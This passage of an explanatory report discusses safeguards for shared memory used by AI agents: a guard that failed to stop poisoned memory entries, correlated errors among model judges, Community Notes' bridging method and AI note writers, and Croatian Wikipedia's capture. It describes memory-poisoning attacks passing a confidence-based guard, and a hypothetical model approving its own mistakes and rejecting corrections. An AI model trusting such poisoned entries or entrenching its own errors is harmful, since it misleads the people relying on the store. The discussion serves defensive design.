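The researchers recommend calibrating the threshold more carefully, but this would not have helped with Gemini. Any threshold between 0.40 and 1.00 would have let in the same 82 entries, and the poisoned ones had the same score as the harmless ones. Lowering scores with age doesn't separate them either, since true entries age as fast as false ones. The attacks came with plausible reasons, and the score mostly reflected how convincing the model found those reasons. Both models are now old, but the guard could also compare answers with the correct ones in the dataset, which a working system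 could not do.

Other systems from 2026 depend less on a model's confidence in what it is about to store. MemGuard stores a separate verifier's verdict with each record, and Louck's design bases trust on the channel the material came through.

### Why ten votes can count as two

A vote among several agents would avoid relying on a single guard. If nine voters each answer a yes-or-no question correctly two times in three, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 86% of the time. The benefit shrinks quickly when the voters tend to make the same mistakes.

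The formula used earlier for groups of forecasters shows by how much. Suppose each rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two raters have correlation $r$. The variance of the average error of $n$ raters is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\big(1 + (n-1)\,r\big)}{n}$$

If the errors of $n$ raters each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, their average error has variance $\sigma^2(1 + (n-1)\,r)/n$. The average error of $m$ independent raters has variance $\sigma^2/m$. The two variances are equal when $m = n/(1 + (n-1)\,r)$. With $r = 0.5$, ten raters are equivalent to $10/5.5 \approx 1.8$ independent raters and a hundred are equivalent to about 1.98. The equivalent number stays below 2 however many raters are added.

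*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. In the main test, each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The models averaged 67.5% accuracy, the best scored 71.8%, and their majority vote scored 72.0%. The vote would have scored about 94% if the models' errors had been independent, according to Kohli's simulation. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

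Many of these questions were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. Kohli allowed for differences in difficulty, but they explained only a small part of the shortfall in this test. People's errors were also correlated, though less so. Kohli estimated that the human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters, depending on the dataset.

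Other studies of model judges give similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product descriptions. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on tasks like Kohli's. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured how 13 judges scored answers from AI models.

| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
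| Kohli | 9 | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | – | 2.0–2.2 |
| *RoPoLL* | 13 | 0.49–0.71 | At most 1.4–2.0 |

The figures for RoPoLL are probably too pessimistic, because they are correlations between the judges' scores rather than their errors. Two judges that are both right will also give similar scores.

Using better models may not stop agents from agreeing on wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement could come from questions whose official answer is wrong, since accurate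 models would tend to choose the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model taking part. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct models were often outvoted. The SynthAVE panel, however, beat every one of its members. Voting also has some value when a team doesn't know which model is best. Kohli's panel did 4.5 percentage points better than its average member.

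Giving more weight to judges with a good record does little to correct shared errors. Kohli tried accuracy-weighted voting and another established method, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and a vote among independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

Choosing more varied judges helps somewhat. In SynthAVE, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Ten judges would be equivalent to 1.7 independent ones at the higher correlation and 2.5 at the lower. Li and colleagues replaced up to two members of small panels with models that were less accurate but made different mistakes. One measure of the panels' diversity rose by between 25% and 56%, and their accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

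Agents that share a store are more likely to make the same errors, because they may all have read the same false entry. If ten of the shop's agents vote on whether clearing the cache fixes the checkout test, they will all find the same eight records of it working. One agent could get better evidence than the vote by rerunning the failed test several times without clearing the cache. Where no such test exists, the voters should at least judge the claim from its original sources before they see what other agents have stored.

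### Agreement between people who usually disagree

In Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

*Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's original title, describes the method. A model learns from all the ratings and predicts how rater $u$ will rate note $n$:

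$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline, and $i_u$ is the rater's general leniency. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place raters and notes on a scale with zero in the middle. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The term $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after the model accounts for viewpoint and leniency. In the original version, X showed a note if $i_n$ was at least 0.40 and rated it unhelpful if $i_n$ was −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings.

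Suppose the baseline is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient ($i_u = 0$), and they belong to two camps with factors of +1 and −1. Nine raters from one camp call a note helpful, which counts as 1, and one rater from the other camp calls it unhelpful, which counts as 0. The note would win an ordinary vote with 90%. But the model can explain every rating by viewpoint alone, with $f_n = 0.5$ and $i_n = 0$:

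$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1 \qquad\qquad 0.5 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$$

The note scores zero, so X doesn't show it. If both camps had given it an average rating of 0.9, the model would set $f_n = 0$ and $i_n = 0.4$, just enough for X to show it. The real system also pulls scores towards zero, which mainly holds back notes with few ratings.

The model estimates each rater's position from their ratings, without anyone assigning raters to camps. In practice, these positions closely follow the left-right scale in politics.

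There is evidence that the notes influence readers. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, cites one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. It also cites a check of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. That result covers only one subject, and agreement between political camps doesn't guarantee accuracy on others.

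### AI writers and human raters

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes while only people rate them. X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. By June 2026, one AI writer run by Miller and colleagues was producing 52% of the notes that X showed to everyone.

AI writers have to earn the right to publish, and their allowance depends on their record. A new writer's 50 most recent test notes must pass automatic checks for working links, abusive language and likely helpfulness. After that, the system calculates the writer's hit rate over the previous 14 days:

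$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{helpful} - \text{unhelpful}}{\text{helpful} + \text{unhelpful} + \text{undecided}}$$

A writer with 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 80 undecided ones has a hit rate of 10% and may publish 50 notes a day. A writer with a hit rate of 20% may publish 500. Human writers have an average hit rate of about 1.4%.

This system avoids several of the problems with reputation among agents. A writer gets credit when people judge its note helpful, not when the note merely survives. A writer who abandons a bad record needs a new account with a verified email address and phone number, and has to pass the test again. A writer with a low hit rate can also take up less of the raters' time. But a writer could learn to produce notes that people find helpful without becoming more accurate.

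Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes helpful more often than the human ones. But X showed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

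A team could copy the division of labour more easily than the formula. The formula needs raters with lasting differences of viewpoint, and copies of one model may not differ in any way that matters. Two camps it found among agents might differ only in whether they prefer long entries. The formula guards against one-sided support, but an error that both camps share would still pass as broad agreement.

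The number of ratings is another obstacle. A note effectively needs at least ten, so rating 2,000 entries a day would take at least 20,000 ratings, far too many for the shop's eight developers. For a few disputed entries that many sessions rely on, a team could still apply the principle by requiring approval from two people whose work gives them different reasons to object, such as a developer who wants faster tests and the person responsible for the data those tests might delete.

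### How trusted editors captured Croatian Wikipedia

Reputation and voting both rely on a community's trusted members deserving that trust. A small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 until 2020 and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. Its article on Jasenovac, a Second World War concentration and extermination camp, called it a "collection and labor camp". *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) compares this edition with Serbian Wikipedia, which was similar in age, language and appeal to nationalists but largely avoided a similar takeover.

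| | Croatian Wikipedia | Serbian Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming an administrator | Depended on personal ties to the ruling group | At first, open to anyone who stayed and edited for a month |
| Removing an administrator | No procedure on the policy page as late as June 2021 | A written procedure |
| Voting on administrators | The group used fake accounts | Voters needed a three-month-old account and recent edits |
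| Political views of editors | Mostly one faction | Evenly split, according to one editor |
| Outside connections | Few projects or partnerships | An active local Wikimedia organisation |

The Croatian group also controlled the people who investigate fake accounts. According to one interviewee, a prominent member of the group installed two of these investigators, and one of them later fabricated evidence to clear himself. The Signpost (2024) reports that the fake accounts made the group's policies seem to have grassroots support. Administrators blocked critics, and many other editors left.

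A reputation score based on surviving edits would probably have strengthened the group's position. The administrators in the group kept their edits in place by reverting and blocking anyone who changed them. The score would therefore have rated them as reliable and their critics as unreliable, and given the administrators' next reverts even more weight.

The comparison rests on 15 interviews and two main cases, so it can't establish which difference mattered most. Serbian Wikipedia also had more potential editors, because more people speak Serbian. Two former administrators who reportedly played key roles in the capture did not respond to the researchers, and most participants saw capture as a threat.

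Outsiders could have acted much sooner. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, reports that editors had been complaining since about 2007. An assessment commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation put the blame on the failure of the process that handles complaints across Wikipedias. It recommended choosing administrators jointly with the neighbouring language editions, and warned that the banned administrators might return under new accounts.

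Agents can produce a similar result without a political motive. If one model writes the shop's entries, reviews them and tidies the store, it may save a mistake, approve it, and then reject corrections because they contradict the existing entries. People who rely on the store would see a consistent set of approved entries.

The Croatian case suggests several precautions. The person who appoints reviewers should not also audit them, and reviewers should not be able to alter the logs of their own decisions. The team needs a written procedure for removing a trusted agent or reviewer. Someone from another team should regularly examine a sample of rejected corrections, because that is where the truth is most likely to be in a captured store. That person also needs the authority to restore an entry and suspend the reviewer who rejected it, since Croatian Wikipedia's critics spent more than a decade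 reporting problems to people who did not fix them.
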